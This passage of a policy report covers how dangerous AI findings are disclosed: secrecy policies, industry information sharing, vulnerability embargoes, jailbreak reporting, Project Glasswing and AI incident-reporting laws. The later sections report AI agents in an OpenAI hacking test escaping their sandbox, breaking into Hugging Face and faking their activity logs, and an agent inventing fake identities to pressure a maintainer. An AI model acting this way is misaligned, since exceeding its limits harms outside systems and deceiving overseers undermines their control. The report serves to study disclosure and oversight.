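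In 2018 MIRI made its research "nondisclosed-by-default". Results would stay inside the institute unless staff decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific safety benefit. MIRI feared an idea meant to make AI safer could also help others build more capable AI sooner. It also hoped researchers would think more freely if they didn't have to judge whether each idea was safe to publish.

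Under the policy, outsiders couldn't correct mistakes or build on the work, and potential recruits couldn't see what they would be joining. At the end of 2020 MIRI reported that the research had progressed too slowly and that it was changing direction. Outsiders can't tell whether the secrecy kept anything dangerous from spreading. It couldn't stop another group from having the same ideas, because MIRI had no agreement with anyone else.

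The leading companies withhold much more than they used to. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it didn't disclose the model's size, training data or training method, citing both competition and safety. In 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had begun delaying some papers on generative AI by six months to protect its lead. Companies hold back for longer when doing so is also profitable, but outsiders can't tell whether they are keeping a particular secret to protect the public or their business.

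Even when a company profits from keeping a method secret, the secret may not last long. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before answering, but did not explain how to train one. The Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable open-weight model in January 2025, together with a paper describing its method. DeepSeek had made no promise to hold back and had good commercial reasons to publish.

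### What the AI companies tell each other

In July 2023, leading AI companies promised the White House, in *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023), to work toward sharing information about "dangerous or emergent capabilities". Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry nonprofit, the same month. All its members signed an information-sharing agreement in March 2025, which the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes as voluntary and narrow. It covers three kinds of information:

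- flaws in AI models, such as *jailbreaks*, which are prompts that get round a model's safeguards;
- threats from people trying to steal or manipulate models;
- "capabilities of concern", such as help with biological weapons, cyberattacks or a model's ability to act autonomously.

The companies taking part are Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to the Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). They may use what they learn only for safety and security, for example to improve tests, detect attacks or strengthen safeguards.

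This is very different from Breit's scheme, in which physicists agreed to tell outsiders less. Forum members agree to share more with each other, and nothing the Forum has published requires them to delay a paper or a model. That makes the arrangement most useful when a rival can fix something. For example, if a researcher at one company finds a jailbreak that works on every company's models, its rivals need to hear about it.

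Sharing a dangerous capability is riskier, because a rival's engineers can't forget what they have learned when they plan their next model. This also makes the rules on permitted use hard to police. A commenter on *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem* pointed out that the Forum's full agreement isn't public and that outsiders don't know whether or how the Forum enforces it. The commenter still thought private channels could help, because company lawyers might let researchers share sensitive work with other laboratories even if they wouldn't let them publish it.

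In February 2026, the Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reported that members had exchanged security flaws, collections of jailbreaks and better safety procedures, and had used them to make their models safer. It gave no figures, so readers can't tell how often companies share findings about the most alarming capabilities. Members also use the Forum to protect their business. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported that the three companies were exchanging signs that Chinese competitors were using their models' answers to build rival models.

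The Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* recommends publishing a biological test's general method and main findings, and giving detailed threat scenarios only to trusted networks of governments, researchers and other developers. It says companies should share specific weaknesses in a model only with those who need to act on them, until someone fixes the weakness or a set period, such as 12 months, passes. If a model has crossed a danger threshold, the company might publish little beyond the overall level of risk.

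A year is longer than most estimates of how far open-weight models trail the leading closed ones. By then, many people might have a model with the same ability and no warning of what it can do. Experts also disagreed about whether to publish techniques for getting the most out of a model. Many wanted them published so that others could repeat the tests, but the Forum found too little consensus and assigned the techniques to trusted networks.

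### Where competition law sets limits

In 2026 the companies began discussing something closer to a pact. In July more than 1,200 employees of AI companies signed a petition for an international framework that could slow AI development. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that the signatories accepted that no company could realistically slow down alone. In a prisoner's dilemma, everyone would be better off if all held back, but each does better by going ahead whatever the others do. Joliot's team had reasoned similarly about publishing first.

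In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that certain safety conversations between companies would need a narrow waiver from competition law. Two days later, Sam Altman of OpenAI said that his company wouldn't wait for one. The next day OpenAI confirmed that it had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks, according to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026).

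On 18 September four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies illegally agreed to improve their products more slowly. The Sherman Act, the main US competition law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. The plaintiffs rely on public statements and press reports, not leaked documents. They argue that Amodei's request for a waiver shows the companies knew the legal risk, and that going ahead anyway shows intent, but they don't claim that the safety concerns are fake.

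US courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms, and they may not count benefits to safety. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected engineers' argument that they had to ban competitive bidding to protect the public from unsafe buildings. One of the antitrust experts quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) cited that case as a reason to doubt that regulators could excuse a slowdown because it made AI safer. Most of the experts opposed a special exemption, and many wanted official guidance instead. A company can, for instance, ask the Justice Department whether it would challenge a plan.

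How much of this applies to a dangerous finding depends on what the companies agree to do. Exchanging jailbreaks so that each company can repair its own model doesn't restrict what anyone sells, and neither does agreeing to publish a paper without its instructions for making a pathogen. Agreeing to postpone a model because it can write such instructions is much legally riskier, since customers would lose a product that competition might have given them. The antitrust lawyer Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that the companies already have more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests.

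### Who gains from a pact

Critics suspect the companies want protection from competitors. Daniel Hanley and Arnav Rao called the request for an exemption "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026). Zack Kass, a former OpenAI executive, described the companies' proposals as "cartel-like" in Information Age's *AI giants 'want cartel-like policy', former OpenAI exec says* (2026). The Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", an attempt to keep newcomers out, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

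A pact to share secrets can also entrench its members. Six large companies now share attacks, tests and defences that a new developer has to work out alone. Szilard hoped to use such an advantage in 1939, arguing that Joliot would eventually have to join because the Americans would see his published results and he wouldn't see theirs. That pressure works only if the members will admit outsiders. The Forum said in February that it planned to include other frontier developers, starting with a pilot, but in May it still listed only its six members.

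Another objection is that a pact binds only those who are already cautious. Joliot's refusal was enough to end the 1939 plan, and McMillan and Abelson nearly gave away Turner's secret even though they had not refused to hold back. Today, neither DeepSeek nor the makers of GLM-5.3 belong to the Forum. Anthropic raised the same problem when it weakened its promise to pause.

The objection is weaker when the pact covers only a few dangerous details. A company gives up little by leaving a pathogen's design out of a paper, and others don't gain much commercially by publishing it. Even a leaky agreement could still give those preparing defences extra months. The companies could make the agreement harder to abuse by opening it to any developer that meets the same security rules, setting an end date for each secret, and letting outside scientists decide what to withhold, as Breit's subcommittee did.

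## Warning those who can fix the problem first

A pact among rivals can fail if one of them refuses to join. Researchers who find software flaws usually take the less ambitious step of warning the people who can fix them. Under *coordinated vulnerability disclosure*, the finder tells those people first, everyone involved keeps quiet for an agreed period, and the details become public after a fix or when a deadline passes.

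### From report to publication

In the simplest case, the finder writes to the vendor, the company or volunteer project that maintains the software. If the vendor doesn't answer, or the flaw affects many vendors at once, the finder can ask a coordinator for help. The best-known coordinator is CERT/CC, which Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute has run since 1988. CERT/CC describes its procedure roughly like this:

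1. The finder sends CERT/CC a report.
2. CERT/CC checks the report and decides whether to take the case. It turns down some valid reports because the flaw is minor or its staff are too busy.
3. CERT/CC contacts the vendor and sets an embargo, a period in which those who know of the flaw keep it from everyone else.
4. The vendor develops a patch. CERT/CC helps to test it and to warn "downstream" companies, whose products contain the vendor's code.
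5. A week or two before publication, CERT/CC shows the vendor and the finder a draft notice.
6. On the agreed day they publish what the flaw is and how to get the patch. The flaw also receives a CVE number, a standard label that lets everyone refer to the same flaw.

If the vendor never replies, CERT/CC tries to alert the downstream companies and then publishes anyway. The finder can break the embargo at any time, so the arrangement depends on goodwill.

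Under its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, CERT/CC publishes a flaw 45 days after it is reported, whether or not a patch exists. It may publish sooner if attackers are already using the flaw, and later if the repair requires changing a technical standard or a core part of an operating system. Google's Project Zero, a team that searches for unknown flaws in widely used products, allows 90 days. Anthropic has similar rules for the flaws its models find in other people's software. VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software flaws, has summarised those rules.

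| Whose deadline | Time to fix | Possible extension | When the details come out |
|---|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC | 45 days | Negotiable | At the deadline, patch or no patch |
| Project Zero, most flaws | 90 days | 14 days, if a fix is nearly ready | 30 days after a fix, or at the deadline if there is none |
| Project Zero, flaws that attackers already use | 7 days | 3 days | As above |
| Anthropic | 90 days | 14 days, with broader exceptions | 45 days after a patch |

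Willis (2021) introduced Project Zero's 30-day wait to give users time to install the patch. The wait protects them less than it used to, because AI models can now turn a published fix into a working attack.

In July 2025 Project Zero began publishing an early notice within about a week of reporting a flaw. The notice lists the vendor, the product, the date of the report and the deadline, but no technical details. Willis (2025) explained that a chipmaker may finish a fix long before phone makers put it into their phones. If the phone makers know that a report exists, they can ask the chipmaker about it.

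Willis doesn't think these notices help attackers, since everyone already assumes that complex software has flaws. This seems right for a single notice. An attacker learns almost nothing from "somebody found a flaw in Windows", whereas Google's announcement of its quantum circuits showed that one specific problem had a better answer. But many notices together may reveal more. On 3 November 2026, 30 of the 44 open reports on Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* page concerned Apple's image-handling software, which an attacker could reasonably take as a hint about where to look.

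### Why finders set deadlines

In the 1990s many vendors ignored private reports, sometimes for years, so frustrated researchers turned to full disclosure and posted flaws on public mailing lists such as Bugtraq. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier defended this practice in *Debating Full Disclosure* (2007). He wrote that keeping flaws secret assumes that attackers can't find them on their own and that companies will pay to fix flaws the public hasn't heard of, and he thought both assumptions were false. Vendors have to pay for patches, but an unpublicised flaw costs them very little because their customers suffer the attacks.

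Google Project Zero (2019) reports that Google's researchers let vendors choose the disclosure date for over a decade, and that many fixes took more than six months while some never came. Under Project Zero's deadline, one vendor responded 40% faster and another doubled the frequency of its security updates. By July 2025, vendors had fixed 95.5% of 2,131 flaws in time. These figures are encouraging, but they come from the team that made the policy, and vendors may have been getting faster for other reasons.

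Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010) offer better evidence in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*. They used records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, a security website, to compare how quickly vendors released patches before and after a flaw became public. Disclosure multiplied the chance of a release at any given moment by nearly two and a half. A vendor with a 4% chance of releasing a patch in a particular week would have a nearly 10% chance once the flaw was public. Vendors also responded faster to severe flaws, and open-source projects were quicker than closed-source vendors.

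The Shape of Code (2016), a blog about software evidence, plotted similar data covering 2001 to 2003, which Arora and colleagues had made available, and questioned the popular belief that publicity speeds up patches. But a simple plot can mislead if finders tend to report the worst flaws privately, because vendors hurry to fix those anyway. Arora and colleagues' statistical model accounts for severity, so it deserves more weight.

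If publicity multiplied the whole repair rate by 2.5, the best time to publish under the simple model of delay would be when the chance that an attacker already knows reaches 40%, instead of 50%. But the study measured when vendors released patches, and users also have to install them. Vendors also made those decisions more than twenty years ago, and automatic updates have changed the business a great deal since then.

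A finder who sets a deadline can threaten to publish an unfixed flaw and rarely has to do so. Project Zero argues that even when it does publish one, attackers gain little, because the flaw is usually only one of several that a complete attack needs, and anyone skilled enough to do the rest could probably have found another way in. Its argument also relies on such cases being rare, and from February 2015 to July 2025, only 60 of 1,927 flaws became public without a patch.

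The list from November 2026 suggests that the pressure still works. Among 57 reports made and closed that year, the median time to a fix was 42 days, and only three took more than 90. Another six reports had passed their deadline with no fix. Five of those concerned Google's own Android or Pixel products, and two had been waiting for 231 days. The team applies its deadline to its employer too, but can't force it to fix problems on time. For 46 of the 57 closed reports, Project Zero didn't know when the fix first reached a user's device.

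### The DNS flaw of 2008

Deadlines are hardest to arrange when one flaw affects many vendors. In early 2008 the security researcher Dan Kaminsky found a weakness in the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates website names into the numerical addresses computers use. An attacker could use it to send people to a fake site even if they typed the right name. The weakness was in the design of DNS, so most DNS software had it, regardless of vendor.

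Kaminsky contacted Paul Vixie, whose organisation maintained the most widely used DNS program. On 31 March, sixteen experts met at Microsoft's headquarters and agreed that all the vendors would release patches on the same day. If one company had released its patch first, it would have given attackers a clue about the flaw in the others' software. The group kept the secret for more than three months, and on 8 July Microsoft, Cisco and many others published their patches together.

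Kaminsky wanted administrators to have about a month to install the patches before a conference talk in August, and asked other researchers not to speculate in public until then. Thirteen days later, on 21 July, Thomas Dullien, a researcher who hadn't been briefed, posted a guess close to the truth. Matasano, a security firm that knew the details, then published them on its blog. It soon removed the post and apologised, but readers had already copied it. Attack code was available within days, when roughly half the people using Kaminsky's online test were still unprotected.

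The vendors kept quiet because there were few of them and each needed the time to protect its own customers. Researchers outside the group had no such reason, and the announcement prompted them to look for the flaw. Google's later announcement about its quantum circuits had a similar effect. A finder can therefore expect a secret to last much longer before the announcement than after it. Thirteen days was still useful, since administrators who patched quickly were safe before the attack code appeared.

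### Spectre and Meltdown

Spectre and Meltdown, found in the next decade, took even longer to repair. They were flaws in the design of processors, the chips that run programs, and could let one program read another's data. They affected most computers and phones. Jann Horn of Project Zero reported them to Intel, AMD and Arm on 1 June 2017. Other researchers found them independently and agreed to keep quiet too.

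Nobody could replace all the processors affected by Meltdown and Spectre within the 90 days that Google's Project Zero usually allows before publishing a flaw. Chipmakers, operating-system developers and cloud companies had to change their software and test it together, so they planned to publish on 9 January 2018. Google published on 3 January, 216 days after reporting the flaws. Project Zero lists this as one of ten exceptions to its deadlines in more than 2,100 cases.

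The embargo ended six days early because outsiders could see part of the repair work. Linux developers work in public, and people noticed them making a large and unusually urgent change without explaining why. On 2 January The Register, a technology news site, reported that Intel's chips had a serious flaw, and others began working out the details.

A second dispute was about who had been in the group. Intel told the US government about the flaws only after the news had broken. It had already told some customers, including the Chinese companies Lenovo and Alibaba, as The Wall Street Journal reported. US lawmakers worried that China's government could have learned of the flaws before their own did. Intel said it had seen no sign that attackers were using the flaws, and no public evidence shows that China used them.

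Smaller cloud companies and some operating-system projects also complained that they had to start from nothing while their larger competitors had patches ready. CERT/CC wasn't in the group either. It first publicly advised replacing the processor, which was impractical, but soon recommended installing updates instead.

Project Zero normally refuses to share its reports with other affected organisations because, it says, wider sharing has led to leaks, slower patches and arbitrary decisions about who to include. But a small group can leave out people whom everyone will ask for advice on publication day. A finder could at least tell a coordinator or government agency shortly before then, which would have prevented CERT/CC's mistake at little risk. Even with seven months to prepare repairs, Intel had to withdraw some of its first updates in January 2018 because they made computers restart unexpectedly.

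### What changes when the finding is about AI

Researchers can follow CERT/CC's procedure unchanged if an AI model discovers a flaw in a web server, but the procedure is less suited to findings about what the model itself can do.

There may be no patch for such an ability and no one clearly responsible for fixing it. If a model can help someone design a pathogen, its developer can train it to refuse, but that doesn't remove the ability. Vaccine makers and DNA synthesis companies may also be able to help defend against misuse, and Microsoft researchers warned synthesis companies about one such danger before publishing. Different companies also train their models on similar data with similar methods, so the same trick may work on many models.

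The procedure can work well when a single company controls the model. In 2023 a group of researchers, several of them at Google DeepMind, found that they could make ChatGPT recite parts of its training data, including people's contact details. They told OpenAI on 30 August and published 90 days later. OpenAI could change ChatGPT because it ran the service on its own computers.

O'Brien and colleagues designed a version for cases without an obvious vendor, which they call coordinated disclosure of dual-use capabilities. A dual-use capability is useful for both harm and defence. The finder would report the capability to the model's developer and to a coordinator, ideally an office of the US government. The coordinator would judge how serious the report was and pass it to the agency responsible for that kind of danger. That agency would bring together those able to respond, such as other departments,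 AI companies and DNA synthesis firms.

In one of their two invented examples, a company discovers partway through training that its model has become much better at finding and exploiting flaws in critical infrastructure. The company tells the coordinator, which alerts CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. CISA confirms the result and warns the National Security Council, while the company improves its protection against theft. Government agencies and the company then use the model to find and patch flaws in power grids and similar systems. A year later, a hostile country has an equally capable model, but its cyberattacks do very little damage.

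In their other example, an improved open-source tool for biological design gives real help with making pathogens. Nobody can withdraw the tool, so the warning can only let governments follow its development and gradually prepare countermeasures.

The proposal gives more detail about who should receive a report than about how quickly they must act. O'Brien and colleagues list the lack of deadlines among the gaps in today's reporting. Deadlines would be hard to set, because publishing an unsolved danger after 90 days is meant to put pressure on a vendor, and there may not be one. The first example also assumes that defenders can find and repair the important flaws within a year. Project Glasswing later tested nearly the same idea.

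In *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, Longpre and colleagues (2025) address a broader and more ordinary class of problem than breakthroughs in what AI can do. They count any behaviour that breaks a system's safety, security or other policies as a flaw. They want a standard report form that records which version of the system the finder used, how to reproduce the flaw and how often it is likely to occur. Frequency matters because a model may behave badly once in a thousand attempts, whereas a conventional software bug usually appears every time someone follows the same steps.

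They also want companies to promise not to sue or ban researchers who follow agreed rules. Like Stanford CRFM, they favour a coordination centre that routes reports to everyone affected. This suits flaws that several developers can each fix separately, but it would be riskier for a dangerous capability because some recipients might copy it.

### Reporting jailbreaks

Jailbreaks are the most like ordinary software flaws, because a model's developer can often block one once it knows how it works. Researchers still struggle to report them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, found that only OpenAI and Anthropic offered definite ways to report jailbreaks. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI excluded them from their programmes for reporting security flaws.

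In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI's safety address to report a *universal* jailbreak, which works on many kinds of harmful request. The email included partly redacted evidence that the model would give instructions for a chemical weapon, but received only an automated reply. Google directed people to the feedback buttons in its products, which offer no way to describe a method and no confirmation that anyone has read the complaint.

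OpenAI and Anthropic pay for jailbreaks that produce help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Researchers have to be accepted and sign a non-disclosure agreement to take part. Anthropic's agreement stops them from discussing a jailbreak without permission, even after the company has fixed it. It is unclear whether they may warn another company whose model has the same weakness. Such an agreement is in effect an embargo with no deadline, so it removes the pressure that a deadline is supposed to create.

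There is a reasonable case for keeping some details secret permanently. A prompt that no longer works on one model may work on another, and the answer it produced could still help someone build a weapon. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept this and would keep complete prompts and harmful answers confidential. They would let researchers describe the problem publicly in general terms after a fix or a deadline, and tell governments and other affected companies before then. The public would still learn of the company's failure, but not the dangerous details.

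The companies also make their own judgments of how serious a jailbreak is, often by unpublished criteria. They have a reason to rate it low, because they like to advertise how well their safeguards survived testing. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that fear of lawsuits may discourage companies from even acknowledging reports, since a record of the warning could later help someone prove negligence. This is plausible, but the SpaceXAI case could equally have happened because too few people were assigned to read reports.

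Much of their evidence comes from their own experience, and Gleave runs FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for developers. They describe one programme that avoids most of the problems. Anyone can report jailbreaks that unlock cyberattack help from Anthropic's Fable 5 model. They don't have to sign a non-disclosure agreement, and they can agree on a publication date with Anthropic and tell other vendors. Anthropic set up the programme after the US government suspended access to the model over a reported jailbreak. Anthropic and partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google have also published a scale for rating such jailbreaks.

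A shared reporting channel is also emerging. In July 2026, researchers from six US universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports of AI flaws into CERT/CC's existing process. It can't force a company to respond, but researchers can use it when a company sends only an automated reply.

### Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. It didn't release the model to the public, but under Project Glasswing it gave access to organisations that maintain important software so that they could search their own code for flaws first. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* page calls this a "head start" for defenders.

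Quartz (2026) reported that the partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco and CrowdStrike, and that Anthropic offered up to $100 million in credits for using the model. About 50 organisations had access at first. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), they found more than 10,000 serious flaws in less than two months, and in June the company invited about 150 more organisations, including power, water, telecommunications and healthcare providers. Engadget reported in *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners* that Anthropic estimated a major attack on most of its partners could affect over 100 million people.

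Anthropic kept the model away from attackers but announced its abilities publicly. The announcement was probably unavoidable, because hundreds of security teams couldn't have patched thousands of flaws without anyone asking why. It also warned organisations outside the programme to prepare.

The head start had no fixed end. Todd reports in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* that Anthropic was still limiting the later Mythos 5.1 to a small set of vetted organisations, and that in October it reorganised Glasswing and another programme into three levels of access. But the open-weight GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview in September, so the original partners had a head start of about five months and those who joined in June had about three, compared with the year O'Brien and colleagues had imagined.

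Little is known about how much the partners repaired in that time, because they can patch their own products without announcing who found the flaw. Anthropic does publish figures for the open-source software it scans itself. Its models produce a list of candidate flaws. Six outside security firms then try to reproduce them, estimate how serious they are, and write reports for the maintainers. Some maintainers ask for the unchecked findings instead.

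| Open-source findings | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of those reported | 6% | 12% |

The May figures for reports and patches come from Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, and the November figures come from the dashboard itself (Anthropic, 2026).

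Critics have used a lower number. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted only 217 fixes, just 15 of them since September, and called the result a "staggering failure". Cornelißen's *Glasswing* (2026) explains why the numbers differ. The 217 are findings that Anthropic's public ledger labels as fixed, while the 629 include every reported flaw for which the maintainers have released a fix, even if they never answered the report. The larger figure is a better measure of whether users can protect themselves. Even by that count, maintainers had patched only about one reported flaw in eight.

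That share makes progress look a little worse than it is, since Anthropic had sent many of the reports recently and a good patch takes time. Some reports also describe flaws that the maintainers already knew about or don't intend to fix. But between the two dates, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and maintainers patched about three. At that rate, they would need almost four years to clear the remaining reports even if no more arrived.

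### When defenders can't keep up

How much defenders can fix after an early warning depends on how fast they work. Suppose, with invented numbers, that volunteers can fix 10 flaws a month. A five-month head start lets them fix 50, whether they hear about 60 flaws or 600. If 30 valid reports arrive each month, the backlog grows by 20 a month. After six weeks, 30 reports are waiting, which is three months of work, so every later report will miss a 90-day deadline.

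The volunteers could cope better if they knew which 50 flaws were the most dangerous, but the models' ratings don't help much. Cornelißen cites an analysis in which Claude rated 91.5% of its findings as critical or high severity, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. When nearly every finding is rated urgent, maintainers have to read them all to decide which to fix first.

False alarms also take up time. The outside firms confirmed 94.2% of the findings they checked, but they had checked only about 17% of the candidates. The results were worse for curl, a program that transfers data for a huge number of other programs. VulnCheck says curl's maintainers rejected 19 of 34 reports from Anthropic as not being vulnerabilities, confirmed six as minor and had not yet assessed nine. Curl has been heavily examined, so the reports to other maintainers may well be better.

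Anthropic therefore has to choose between sending maintainers more reports than they can handle and holding findings back. Anthropic says its policy is to pace its reports to what maintainers can handle, and some have asked it to slow down. But by November the outside firms had confirmed 6,009 flaws, and Anthropic had passed on only 1,862 of their findings. That leaves about 4,100 confirmed flaws (including some duplicates) that Anthropic knows about and the maintainers may not. Such a collection would be very valuable to a thief. Other people with capable models can also find these flaws before Anthropic reports them, as VulnCheck warned, and the number of findings marked as duplicates rose from two to more than 1,600 between September and November.

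Large numbers of unfixed flaws also weaken the case for deadlines. Project Zero can accept the risk of publishing a flaw without a patch because it rarely has to. If Anthropic published thousands of unpatched flaws on day 90, attackers could choose the easiest to exploit, and the extra pressure wouldn't help volunteers who were already working as fast as they could. If it postponed every deadline, a company that had ignored its reports would get more time too. A sensible rule would give more time to maintainers who are clearly working through the reports and keep the deadline for those who aren't.

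So far there is little sign that attackers have benefited. VulnCheck knew of 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic and found that attackers had used two of them. The patches may have come in time, or most of the flaws may never have been very useful to an attacker. The count doesn't include unnoticed attacks or flaws that are still secret.

Some projects have begun to adapt. Since 26 October, curl has accepted reports of low- and medium-severity flaws only in public, so its maintainers no longer have to manage an embargo for each one. Attackers learn of those flaws at once, but they can do little with them, and more people can help with the repairs. Finders can also help by testing each flaw before reporting it and including a patch. Cornelißen runs a much smaller AI search that checks every finding before reporting it, and says that maintainers have fixed the flaws in 80% of its 120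 reports. Such care is harder with 5,000 reports, but a finder who can't manage it for all of them could send the most dangerous ones first.

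## Telling the government: legal duties and what happens to a report

Governments can give orders, draw on secret intelligence and warn a whole industry at once. A software maintainer can fix a flaw but can't order a power company to install the fix, and no maintainer is responsible for a model's ability to help make a biological weapon. A few governments now require AI companies to report certain events, but these rules don't cover most alarming capability findings, so whether a government hears of one still depends mainly on whoever found it.

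### What the law requires

California's reporting rules are in SB 53, the Act that also protects whistleblowers at AI companies. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect in January 2027. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) notes that Illinois has also enacted a law that includes incident reporting. In Europe, the AI Act covers the most capable general-purpose models, and the European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce its rules for them since 2 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

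| Law | Who must report | To whom | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations | The Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency | 15 days after discovering a critical safety incident |
| New York's RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | As in California | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours after concluding, or having good reason to believe, that one has occurred |
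| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10^25 operations | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay" after a serious incident, or 2 to 15 days under the code of practice |

In both states, a developer must alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

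The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a critical safety incident as any of four events:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk, such as an AI-assisted attack that kills more than 50 people, actually causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model and somebody dies or is injured;
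- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

Only the last of these can apply before anyone is harmed, and it doesn't count if the deception happened in a test designed to provoke it. New York's definition is nearly the same, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). New York's deadline is harder to evade because a company that knows the main facts can't gain time by delaying its formal conclusion.

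The EU's definition of a serious incident covers death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. The Act sets no deadline in days, but the code of practice, which developers can sign to show how they comply, does. Signatories have 2 days to report a disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach (including the theft of model weights), 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm. They then send updates every 4 weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

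The maximum fines differ widely. California can fine a company up to $1 million for each violation, and New York up to $3 million for repeat violations. The EU can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with $40 billion in revenue could owe $1.2 billion. California's fines apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but California's Act sets no fine if they don't.

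### Incidents and capabilities

None of these laws requires a company to report a dangerous capability as soon as it finds one. A duty to report capabilities would give defenders more time than a duty to report incidents, because it would start when a test showed that something could go wrong, rather than after something had gone wrong.

Officials do learn about some capabilities indirectly. Large developers must send California a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using a model internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. They must also publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release a model. New York copies both rules. In Europe, developers who sign the code give the AI Office a detailed report on a model's risks by the time they release the model.

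These reports may arrive late. A company that finds a dangerous ability the day after sending its quarterly summary can wait almost three months to report it. That is about half the time by which the best closed models lead open-weight ones in cyberattack ability.

Other findings trigger no duty to report. Anthropic didn't have to tell any of these authorities about its attacks on HAWK and lattice cryptography, or about the thousands of flaws its models found in other people's software. In California and New York, a company whose model weights are stolen has to report the theft only if it leads to death or injury. The deception category covers only a model that deceives its own developer, so it would not cover an agent that invents fake identities to pressure an outside maintainer, as one did in AISI's exercise.

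The first serious test of these definitions was OpenAI's July break-in at Hugging Face. About 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days, according to a later lawsuit complaint, and nobody was physically hurt. Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. One reason is that SB 53 excludes the kind of safety test OpenAI was running, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

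The exclusion covers only tests designed to provoke deception, whereas OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. METR's investigation found that the agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, which looks like deceiving the developer. A stricter official could have argued that the deception category applied, but would also have had to show a materially higher catastrophic risk.

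The 15-day limit is also a weakness. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI publicly admitted its role within days. Even if SB 53 had covered the attack, OpenAI could have waited to report it to the state until after the public knew. OpenAI said it had voluntarily told law enforcement and other authorities.

Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, believes his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the attack. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that bill in 2024. OpenAI had also opposed SB 53, but in August it asked California to strengthen the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

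European law may have required more. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face attack under the AI Act, but that companies may not have to report future incidents. That may be because the Act largely exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market. The July attack involved both GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model that OpenAI had not released. If only the unreleased model had been involved, the case for a duty to report would have been weaker.

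Companies have responded to the uncertainty differently at different times. OpenAI filed a serious incident report that the law might not have required, according to Hennis (2026) in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*. But it filed no formal report about an incident known as RubyGems, the Commission confirmed in Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. The AI Office already knew about that incident and was in contact with the company. The AI Office doesn't have to rely on what companies volunteer, and has demanded details from OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in their cybersecurity tests, according to Stegmüller in *Hugging-Face-Hack*.

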